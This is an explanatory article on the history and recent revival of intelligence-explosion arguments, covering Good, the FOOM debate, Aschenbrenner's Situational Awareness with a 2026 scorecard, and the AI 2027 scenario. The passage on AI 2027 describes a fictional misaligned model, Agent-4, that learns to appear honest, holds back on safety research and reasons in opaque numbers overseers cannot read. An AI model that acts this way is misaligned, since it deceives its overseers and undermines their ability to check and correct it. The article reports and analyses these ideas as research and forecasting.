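# How "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement" returned to mainstream debate in 2024 and 2025

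## What do the terms mean, and where did they come from?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building its own successor. Some people expect this loop to lead to an intelligence explosion, a large acceleration of AI progress in which AI does the research and advances that would have taken years take months or less.

Suppose a company's engineers ask an AI model to improve the code they use to train the next model. It finds a change that gets more training out of the same chips. The next model is a somewhat better programmer, and the engineers give it the same job. Parts of this loop already exist. The Oxford researcher Ord (2026) lists several in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: AI that found better optimisation methods for training neural networks (2016), AI that designed a faster way to multiply matrices (2022),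 and recent systems that help write the code for new models and run experiments to improve them. People disagree about what happens after many rounds of the loop.

### Helping, replacing, accelerating

Discussions of recursive self-improvement often conflate AI that helps researchers, AI that replaces them, and progress that keeps speeding up as a result. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in late summer 2025, and 17 described roughly the same path from helping researchers to replacing them. In this path, AI tools first make everyone faster, but human oversight remains the bottleneck. AI then handles whole sub-tasks while people set the direction, and finally runs complete research cycles alone.

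None of that shows whether progress accelerates. Suppose human researchers need twelve months to make training three times as efficient, and AI cuts this to six. The progress multiplier (how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI help than with humans alone) is then two. If it stays at two, each later gain also takes six months. Progress is faster than before but isn't accelerating, even if AI has replaced every human researcher. If instead each gain improves the AI enough to halve the time again, the gains take six months, then three, then six weeks, which is an intelligence explosion. Or each gain may be harder to find than the last, so that the next ones take eight months and then eleven, and the feedback loop dies out. The outcome depends on the returns to research effort, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

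Ord counts all these cases as RSI, from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it. Some writers reserve the term for a loop with no humans in it, so two people can agree on all the facts about a laboratory and still disagree about whether RSI has begun there. Field and colleagues defined "intelligence explosion" for their interviewees as exponential growth in capabilities that, past some point, needs no human intervention.

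### Compute and orders of magnitude

The term "more efficient" also requires a unit of measurement. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which get the same ability from less compute or more ability from the same compute. Effective compute is the physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, give rough yearly multipliers of 1.5 for the computing a dollar buys, 2.5 for developers' spending, and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. At those rates, a company with 1,000 units of compute would have 1,000 × 1.5 × 2.5 = 3,750 units a year later. With algorithms three times as efficient, those units would do as much as 11,250 units would have done with the old algorithms. That is growth of 11.25 times, a little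 over one order of magnitude (OOM), which is a factor of ten. Orders of magnitude are convenient because they can be added instead of multiplied. Growth of one OOM a year for three years is three OOMs, or a thousandfold increase.

The DeepMind team round down to ten and call this conservative because one estimate they cite for the algorithmic gain is closer to sixfold a year. They also stress how uncertain each factor is.

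Only the factor of three comes from better software. A software intelligence explosion is one in which the stock of chips stays fixed, so all the gains have to come from software. For those gains to reach a factor of ten a year, algorithmic progress would have to run at about 2.1 times its present pace, because 3 to the power 2.1 is roughly 10. An explosion would need that multiplier to keep rising while the chips available for experiments do not increase.

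Effective compute isn't intelligence, either. If each equal step in ability takes ten times more of it, as Genewein and colleagues point out, then exponential growth in effective compute buys only steady, linear progress. Ord complains that much recent modelling describes an "efficiency explosion", in which the same quality of AI labour becomes cheap and plentiful, and leaves out the part where the AI gets smarter. (He takes such models as a lower bound, since AI could always work on its own intelligence too.)

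### Good's argument

The case for expecting an explosion at all goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put it in a single paragraph, which unpacks like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
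3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The third step seems to skip a premise, because being a better designer than any human doesn't obviously mean being able to design something better than yourself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the premise that humans designed the machine. If the machine is also a better designer than humans, it can design something more intelligent than the best they can design, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The fourth step is only implicit in Good's paragraph, and it requires every machine in the series to actually do what it is able to do.

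Chalmers restated the argument as three premises, so that a critic would have to choose one to deny. The premises are that there will be AI at human level; that if so, there will soon be AI beyond the most intelligent human; and that if so, there will soon be AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Most writers now call that last kind superintelligence. He allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others, and he set aside "defeaters" such as war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate decision to stop. He conceded that the argument assumes we can measure intelligence and compare it between systems.

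Even in this careful form, the argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. Each gain could be smaller than the one before. Good also compared his machine with a single person, however clever, but individuals do not produce much of the world's technology on their own. People later argued about both gaps.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces Good's idea to a paper Good wrote in 1959, and notes that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Good (1962) thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, and one equal to a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People would then educate the Newton machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper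 one.

Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often omit this condition. Chalmers, for example, ends his quotation just before it.

### From the singularity to FOOM

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted the proviso in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) but didn't believe in it. Speaking at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought our models of the future would stop working once it did. He also thought competition made it unstoppable, since a country that banned such machines would ensure that another got them first. Besides AI, he thought it might come from networks that "wake up", people merging with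 their computers, or biologists improving the brain.

"Singularity" soon meant several things. Chalmers, borrowing a taxonomy from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, distinguishes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accelerating technological change, Vinge's horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and Good's explosion. He also distinguishes an explosion in intelligence from one in speed. Yudkowsky had described the speed explosion in 1996. If computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers themselves run on the computers, the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and so on, with infinitely many completed in four years. Chalmers says physical limits would stop this well before then.

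In *Re: seed AI*, a November 1999 message to the Extropians mailing list, Yudkowsky claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands and can rewrite its own source code. Good's machine, by contrast, designed other machines. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky linked seed AI to the singularity, and Ord credits Yudkowsky's work of that year with the phrase "recursive self-improvement".

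The fullest argument over whether an intelligence explosion would be sudden took place in 2008, on a blog that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and was later collected as an e-book (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2008). Yudkowsky's case rests on what he calls the protected level. Evolution built brains and brains built science, but science never redesigned the brain, so the thing doing the improving stayed nearly constant while its products accumulated. He argues that an AI that rewrites itself has no such fixed part.

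Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) expresses this mathematically. If effort is constant, improvement grows linearly, y = mt. If improvement feeds back into the effort, as when an investor reinvests the interest on a bond, the equation becomes dy/dt = my, whose solution is exponential. He argued that if a whole chain of such processes feeds back into itself, it should either peter out or "go FOOM" (a sound effect, not an acronym). An outcome in between would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

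Readers quickly found weaknesses in the argument. One pointed out that m can take any value, so the equation contains no special dividing line between slow and fast. That is correct, and the equation alone doesn't support Yudkowsky's conclusion. He relied mainly on an argument from scale. For a machine running at two billion steps a second, he argued, the range from a week to a century is narrow, and there's no reason for an AI's progress to fall within it just because humans live on that timescale. Another reader replied that humans would do all the early work, perhaps for years, which ties the process to human time from the start. A third guessed that an AI's code would be small and its "mind" would be a huge mass of learned numbers, hard for the AI itself to rework. This reader wrote that the AI could still build a better successor, but the "self" part of self-improvement might fail. Similarly,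 in the example at the top of this section, a model improves the training of the next model instead of editing itself.

Hanson guessed that the next great economic transition could bring doubling times of a week to a month, but he doubted that one project would race ahead of everyone else. He had already given his reason in *Two draft papers*, a mailing-list message of June 2006. He argued that people share ideas within their own heads far more easily than with others, yet most innovation still comes from ideas passed between people because the wider economy is so much larger. An AI's internal advantage would have to be "enormous" to outweigh that. This argument challenges Good's comparison with a single man. Yudkowsky answered that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, and that we have never seen what one very large mind can do. He also thought the economists' models fitted only humans.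 Hanson thought Yudkowsky's theory was new and untested, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

The debate left behind several terms, including "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes a hard takeoff, or FOOM, as one that takes minutes, days or months and happens locally, in one system. A soft takeoff takes years or decades. Hanson's objection shows why speed and locality are better treated separately, because the whole economy could speed up abruptly without any one system leading it.

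Later work made the question more precise. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky framed it in terms of returns, asking how much further improvement an AI gets by reinvesting its improved thinking, and called the answer an open problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to general readers in *Superintelligence* (2014). He expressed the speed of takeoff as the effort going into improving a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. A takeoff can therefore be fast because the effort rises sharply or because the system turns out to be easy to improve.

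In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone has an AI that transforms everything, someone will have a slightly worse one that already transforms a good deal. Yudkowsky later replied that an AI's impact can jump when its abilities cross a threshold. AlphaFold 2, for example, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding the shapes of proteins, unlike the first AlphaFold. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than recent growth, since the world economy has lately taken about two decades to double.

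### Who was listening before 2024

Most of this took place on mailing lists and blogs. AI researchers had looked at the idea and, on the whole, put it down again. In 2008 their main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, convened a panel of leading figures on the long-term future of the field. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". The group that discussed it suggested outreach to tell the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were. (Some panellists did want researchers to define the term better.)

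Chalmers, who was sympathetic to the idea, wrote in 2010 that Good's article had gone largely unappreciated and that the later discussion had mostly taken place in "nonacademic circles, including Internet forums, popular media and books". He had an interest in stressing this neglect because he was trying to end it, but the panel's report supports his account, as does the reception of the Hanson–Yudkowsky e-book. An economist blogging at Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson on gradual change, wondered why Hanson considered superintelligence plausible at all, and offered "two obvious reasons to yawn", one being that observation teaches us more about the world than imagination does.

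Attitudes had begun to change well before 2024. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides written about five years after the 2009 panel, Selman recalls that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed "over-hyped", but reports that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds. He attributes this mainly to machine perception finally starting to work, which is a reason to take AI more seriously in general but not evidence that AI could improve itself. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) wanted governments to prepare for superintelligent AI, but they still call it a "speculative prospect" at the start of *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*.

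## How did "Situational Awareness" argue for an intelligence explosion?

*Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that superintelligence could follow about a year later. Four years earlier, Bostrom and his co-authors had called superintelligent AI a speculative prospect.

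Aschenbrenner was born in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated first in his class at 19. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, reports that he went from Columbia to the charity of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed in 2022, and then to OpenAI. In 2023 he joined its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, citing a leak of internal information. He says the leak was a brainstorming document on safety he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He thinks the real reason was a memo warning that foreign spies could steal the company's models. In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he adds that he received a formal warning after taking those concerns to the board. OpenAI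 denied that raising the concerns led to his dismissal.

Aschenbrenner launched an investment firm alongside the essays. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview from the same month, Patel named its main backers as Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Aschenbrenner therefore stood to profit if other investors came to share his view, which is a good reason to check his numbers but doesn't make them wrong.

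### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner starts by observing that language models have improved predictably with each tenfold increase in effective compute. If that continues, a forecast of effective compute is also a rough forecast of ability. The physical compute used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, a factor of about three, mostly because developers were spending more. Better algorithms added about another half an OOM a year. The best evidence for the algorithmic figure comes from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given score fell at roughly that rate from 2012 to 2021. The research group Epoch AI had a similar but less certain estimate for language models.

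Two gains of half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year add up to one OOM a year, or four OOMs (a factor of 10,000) in four years. Aschenbrenner's best guess was higher, at about five OOMs in the four years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

| OOMs of effective compute | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | Trend rates for four years | His forecast (2023–2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 | 2 | 2–3 |
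| Better algorithms | 1–2 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 4 | 3–6, best guess 5 |

Aschenbrenner wanted to show that another jump as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was on the way. The trend rates alone give four orders of magnitude (OOMs), slightly less than the low end of the earlier jump. His best guess seems to require a training cluster nearly three OOMs larger than GPT-4's, costing $100 billion or more. He called a cluster of that size plausible, and a cluster two OOMs larger than GPT-4's very likely.

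To this count he added "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. One is having the model work through a problem step by step instead of answering at once, which he estimated helped as much on mathematics and reasoning tasks as a more than tenfold increase in compute. He also cited tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates models, in which the GPT-4 base model completed 5% of a set of multi-step tasks. The version OpenAI released completed 20%, and later training, tools and supporting software raised that to nearly 40%.

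He expected the biggest gain to come from longer reasoning. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one). The few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently therefore equaled a few minutes of thought, and several million, four orders of magnitude more, would equal months. In an earlier experiment with the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude of extra computation during play could replace one order of magnitude of training computation. If language models worked the same way, four orders of magnitude of extra reasoning would match about three of training. A model that could also use a computer and learn how a company works would be what he called a "drop-in remote worker".

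Aschenbrenner thought a shortage of training text could break the trend. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, and a large public archive of the web holds only about 30 trillion without duplicates. He expected developers to get round this by having models practise on problems, much as the Go program AlphaGo first copied human games and then improved by playing itself. But he conceded "a very real chance" that progress would stall.

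### The school-age scale

Aschenbrenner compared GPT models to students to explain what AI could do with five more orders of magnitude of effective compute. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler because it could string together a few plausible sentences, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil, and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student who did well on college entrance tests. He argued that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 should produce something like a PhD or an expert, which could then take over AI research.

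Aschenbrenner called such comparisons "difficult and flawed", but his forecast depends heavily on this one. The scaling data don't show how many school years an order of magnitude corresponds to. The extrapolation works only if abilities fall on a single scale, each order of magnitude moves a model about the same distance along it, and doing research comes next after passing exams. A preschooler can also do many things that GPT-2 could not, such as learning a new game by playing it. Aschenbrenner attributed most of GPT-4's failures to hobbling and wrote that the raw intelligence was mostly there. This makes the comparison hard to test, since any task the model fails can be attributed to hobbling.

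The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, an otherwise sympathetic review, objects that Aschenbrenner narrows "general intelligence" to success on tasks like exams and programming problems. (The reviewer also took "hobbling" to mean limits that developers impose for safety and commercial reasons, whereas Aschenbrenner mostly meant that the models still lacked certain skills and tools.) The narrowing weakens his argument only somewhat, because an intelligence explosion only requires AI that can do AI research, and he defined AGI as a system that could fully do that job. Still, exam results are weak evidence that AI can do this research, which largely consists of deciding which experiments are worth running.

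### A hundred million researchers

The second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, opens with Good's paragraph, again without the condition about control, though Aschenbrenner devotes a later chapter to that problem. He avoids Hanson's objection to Good's single machine by imagining more automated researchers than most countries have workers.

He gets its size from a short calculation:

1. By 2027 the industry would have tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, each costing about $1 an hour to run. (Thirty million reproduces his result.)
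2. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, so the chips could produce about a trillion tokens an hour.
3. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour. The chips would therefore match about 170 million people, which he rounds up to 200 million.
4. Keeping half the chips for experiments leaves 100 million.

This assumes that much better models will cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo did, and that a model's token is worth as much as a person's. Aschenbrenner says the exact numbers don't matter much and that he only wants to show the idea is plausible. He also expects the automated researchers to run faster than people. By one estimate he cites, a developer can replace k³ copies of a model with one copy that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, 125 copies become one copy running 25 times as fast, so a hundred million copies at five times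 human speed would become 800,000 at 125 times human speed, or roughly a million at 100 times.

A leading laboratory in 2024 had a few hundred researchers, so 100 million would be several hundred thousand times as many, and the extra speed raises that multiple above a million. Aschenbrenner infers from this only that algorithmic progress would be ten times faster. It would rise from half an order of magnitude a year to five orders of magnitude a year, so a decade of progress would fit into one year.

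He calls the tenfold figure conservative. If the pace of progress is proportional to research effort raised to some power *a*, a tenfold speed-up from a millionfold increase in effort means that 10 = (10⁶)ᵃ, so *a* = 1/6. At that exponent, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 12%, and having ten times as many speeds it up by 47%. A millionfold increase in effort would speed up progress a thousandfold if the exponent were 1/2, and threefold even if it were 1/12.

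His estimate is cautious by that formula, but the formula is a power law, so it doesn't allow for the possibility that research gains level off. If chips are scarce enough, research could stop speeding up after the first hundredfold increase in researchers, and the remaining factor of 10,000 would add nothing. *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a chapter-by-chapter reading, asks why he predicts only a decade of progress in a year rather than a century's worth. It also suggests that 100 million copies would probably lose a lot of effort to communication and duplicate work.

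### Five bottlenecks

Aschenbrenner thinks the most important obstacle is the compute available for experiments, because automated researchers would have no more of it than human ones. He argues that they would use it at least ten times as efficiently. Researchers can test many ideas at small scale. The inventors of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained the original on eight chips in a few days. Aschenbrenner calculated that by 2027 "small scale" would mean the size of GPT-4, and a laboratory could do 100,000 such runs a year. Automated researchers could also check their code exhaustively before starting a run. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well would let most projects use a third to a tenth of the compute. Automated researchers might also learn enough from studying every earlier experiment to predict many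 results without running new ones. Each gain in training efficiency would let the same chips run more experiments.

Much of this argument is informal. His colleagues' range reaches ten only at the top, and he doesn't measure how well an AI can predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. The point about efficiency gains is stronger because it describes a feedback loop, but it helps only once the gains have begun.

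Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with the most compelling version of the compute objection. There are at least tens of thousands of academic machine-learning researchers, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the laboratories do most of the work that advances the best models. Bradbury attributes this to academics' lack of compute, which suggests that extra researchers would add little without more of it. Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand of the academics are comparable in quality, that until recently most did not work on language models, and that the rest can't see the laboratories' unpublished methods and so don't know which problems matter. But academics lack both compute and inside knowledge, so their record can't show which shortage holds them back. He also mentions a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more compute for experiments than OpenAI but did not pull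 ahead, which, if true, would help to separate the two explanations.

Another obstacle is the part of the job that AI can't yet do. If AI did 70% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole job would go only 3.3 times faster (1 ÷ 0.3). A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least 90%. Aschenbrenner accepts this reasoning and builds it into a slower timetable:

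- In 2026–27, automated engineers with blind spots make work 1.5 to 2 times faster.
- In 2027–28, automated researchers handle more than 90% of the job and progress goes at least three times faster.
- In 2028–29, the pace reaches ten times or more, and superintelligence follows.

*Situational Awareness Summarized* treats the delay of only a few years as a gut-level guess. That seems fair, because *From AGI to Superintelligence* offers little support for it beyond the recent pace of progress. Aschenbrenner's reply that economists usually apply this objection to the whole economy is stronger, since an intelligence explosion can begin while people still cut hair and run factories.

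Physics also limits how efficient algorithms can become. Making them another 25 orders of magnitude more efficient would mean training GPT-4 with a handful of arithmetic operations, which is impossible. Aschenbrenner's argument requires only five, about as many as the previous decade had produced, and he points to obvious waste in current methods. Llama 3 uses as much compute to predict the word "and" as to predict the answer to a hard question. People also learn from far less data than models do, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible, but not that researchers are about to discover how to do it.

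The last two objections both start from the fact that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. According to the first, 100 million automated researchers would be just enough to keep progress at its present pace. Aschenbrenner estimates that a laboratory might need thousands of researchers to keep up the trend for four years. The extra difficulty would therefore have to cancel the extra effort of 100 million almost exactly, and he sees no reason to expect that.

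In the second version, progress surges and then fizzles out. Here he offers some "napkin math". Algorithms had become about 100 times more efficient in four years, while research staff at a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold. In terms of the returns to research effort, r, that is a value of about two, because efficiency doubled twice for each doubling of effort. Anything above one would let the loop sustain itself. However, by his own trend rate physical compute also grew a hundredfold in a typical four-year period, and some of the efficiency gains probably came from the larger experiments this made possible. A software intelligence explosion would have to do without that help, so r could be well below two. (He cites growth models that agree with him, and formal work on diminishing returns and compute limits has continued since.)

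Aschenbrenner also argues that a big enough increase in effort would bring a large one-off gain even if r is below one and the loop fades. If r were 0.5, raising cumulative effort by six OOMs would still make algorithms three OOMs, or a thousand times, more efficient. This is probably his strongest reply to the worry about diminishing returns, although a shortage of chips could limit the one-off gain as well. He concludes that an overnight explosion is implausible. His "mainline expectation" is that AI will go from automated researchers to vastly superhuman systems in about a year, or at most a few.

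### The race with China and the reviews

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He argued that American laboratories were guarding their secrets so badly that they were practically giving them to the Chinese Communist Party, and he forecast a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Goldman compares his aim to that of George Kennan's "Long Telegram", which alerted American leaders to the Soviet threat. She reports that investors, policymakers and national security officials passed the essays around.

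Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whose time at OpenAI overlapped with Aschenbrenner's, called the series "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read". An AI governance expert told Goldman that the series packaged what was already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories.

Some AI safety researchers felt betrayed because they thought Aschenbrenner had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch. Goldman found people who agreed with much of Aschenbrenner's case but disliked his encouragement of a race between the US and China. He wrote that there was a real possibility of losing control of the AI, and such a race could make that more likely, because neither government has much reason to wait for safety research if both believe that the winner takes everything.

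Aschenbrenner's politics also drew criticism. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach points out that he professes great faith in the private sector and, three pages later, calls for what Dubach describes as the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. Aschenbrenner also wrote that no startup can handle superintelligence, which is an argument for a government takeover and not just a forecast that one will happen.

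### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

Aschenbrenner's count of OOMs has held up well. The rough yearly rates in Google DeepMind's 2026 report come to 0.57 OOMs for physical compute and 0.48 for algorithms, very close to his estimate of 0.5 for each. Spending has exceeded his forecast of about $500 billion in AI investment worldwide for 2026. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) gives capital spending plans for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that total as much as $740 billion for the year, though that covers more than AI.

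He was also right about longer reasoning. OpenAI released its o1 model within months of the essays, and The New Atlantis calculated that its longest answers were equivalent, at his figure of 100 tokens a minute, to about two days of focused human work. In May 2026 Dubach counted eight technology and infrastructure forecasts that had come true, including long reasoning, electricity as the main constraint on growth, and models mastering GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. Dubach also counted eight failed forecasts about politics and the economy. He argues that a single story with dates works well for predicting things that follow regular curves and badly for things like elections.

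Two other reviews reached broadly similar verdicts, but both relied on AI for some of the work. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, had Anthropic's model Claude check the main claims and a Google model look for mistakes. Edison (2026), in a scorecard also called *Situational Awareness*, warned that AI had probably generated more than 30% of its text. Edison judged three forecasts on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. In an earlier tally, posted as a comment on *How did Leopold do?*, Edison listed the three successes as model capabilities, the pace of scaling, and capital spending.

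Revenue was the clearest miss in Harris's review. Aschenbrenner had extrapolated that a big technology company would earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. In March, three months before that deadline, the highest figure was $60 billion. An error of less than a factor of two is small for a forecast of this kind. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July.

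Aschenbrenner expected models with freely downloadable weights to fall behind as laboratories stopped publishing their methods. Edison marked this forecast wrong, and it matters more to the argument. In the spring of 2026, the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen were, by Edison's estimate, only three to six months behind the best. Aschenbrenner's national security plan depends on the US keeping a long enough lead to use some of that time for safety, and a lead of a few months leaves little time for it.

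Aschenbrenner's fund began with about $225 million and bought shares in companies that supply AI developers with chips, power and data centres, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*. Accounts of its peak range from more than $20 billion to the $45 billion that Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. In July 2026 those shares fell sharply. The fund, which had borrowed heavily to buy them, lost 67% that month and had to sell most of its public holdings to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. It was still up 80% on the year. By November it managed over $10 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, and Aschenbrenner was discussing borrowing again. Stanciuc blames the losses on risk management, not on Aschenbrenner's view of AI. The fund's gains don't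 show that his whole theory is right, because a long boom in AI infrastructure would have raised the same share prices without an intelligence explosion.

Most of the forecasts that can be checked so far come from the first half of Aschenbrenner's argument, which covers compute, spending and what models can do. Edison left open whether AGI would arrive by 2027. On Aschenbrenner's slower timetable, the tenfold acceleration that would amount to an intelligence explosion isn't due until 2028 or 2029.

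## How does the AI 2027 scenario get from coding agents to superintelligence?

In April 2025 five authors published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI agents that write code lead to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner had argued that an intelligence explosion was plausible, and the five tried to describe one in enough detail that readers could later check the story against events.

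Five people wrote *AI 2027*: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who turned the others' material into a readable story. Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which anticipated step-by-step reasoning in language models, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later, and that after leaving in 2024 he founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

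The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments in a crisis. US Vice President JD Vance was among its readers.

### From Agent-1 to the two endings

A fictional company called OpenBrain stands in for whichever laboratory is ahead, with its rivals three to nine months behind. It trains its models to be good at AI research above all, because the more of its research it can automate, the faster it can go. The authors give a progress multiplier for each stage:

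| Date in the story | Model | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after further training | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

These figures cover algorithmic progress as a whole, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments, so they are lower than the speed-up in writing code. They exclude growth in compute, which the authors credit with about half of AI progress. At a multiplier of ten, overall AI progress is therefore only about five times faster.

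A high multiplier can't last forever. Suppose human researchers would halve the cost of training a model like GPT-4 every year. At a hundred times normal speed, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. But if humans would reach diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the AI would reach the same limits after 18 to 37 days. By then the cost would have halved five to ten times, and it would stop falling.

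In the story, Agent-1 is like "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". With Agent-2, every researcher becomes the manager of a team of AIs. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and in March thousands of copies of it help OpenBrain find two big improvements. One lets a model reason in long strings of numbers, which carry far more information than written words but which people can't read. The other is a training loop. OpenBrain lets a model think about a problem for a long time, trains a new model to reach the same answer quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. AlphaGo learned Go in much the same way. The authors guess that by 2027 models will be good enough at judging work for the loop to work on problems with no clear right answer.

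Agent-3 can do any coding task better than OpenBrain's best engineers. The company runs 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Progress is still only four times faster, because experiments take time and Agent-3 is worse than the best people at deciding which ones to run. OpenBrain then trains it to choose experiments better.

Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. Its 300,000 copies think 50 times faster than people do, so they supply the labour of about 15 million researchers. That is less than a sixth of the workforce Aschenbrenner imagined, yet it speeds up AI research five times as much as he projected. Aschenbrenner called his figure conservative, and AI 2027 puts much more weight on the quality of the researchers.

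Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks, but the developers could check its honesty only in a few areas, so it learned to look honest. Researchers notice that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been holding back. In October someone leaks their memo about the misalignment to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4 when the leading Chinese company is two months behind.

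In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues development and superintelligence arrives in December. The authors wrote this ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and then wrote a "slowdown" ending in which humans stay in control. Alexander later summed up the two outcomes as "oligarchy or extinction" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

### How decades of research fit into a year

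The story's pace in 2027 comes from a separate forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assume that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and ask how long superintelligence would take from there with no increase in training compute. They use four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. With 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers.
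- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for the whole job of AI research.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the best human researcher, by twice the gap between that person and the company's median researcher.
- Artificial superintelligence has a similar margin over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help and divide by the progress multiplier.

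| Milestone | Date in the race ending | Forecast date (median and 80% range) | Human-only time to the next milestone (median and 80% range) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
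| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
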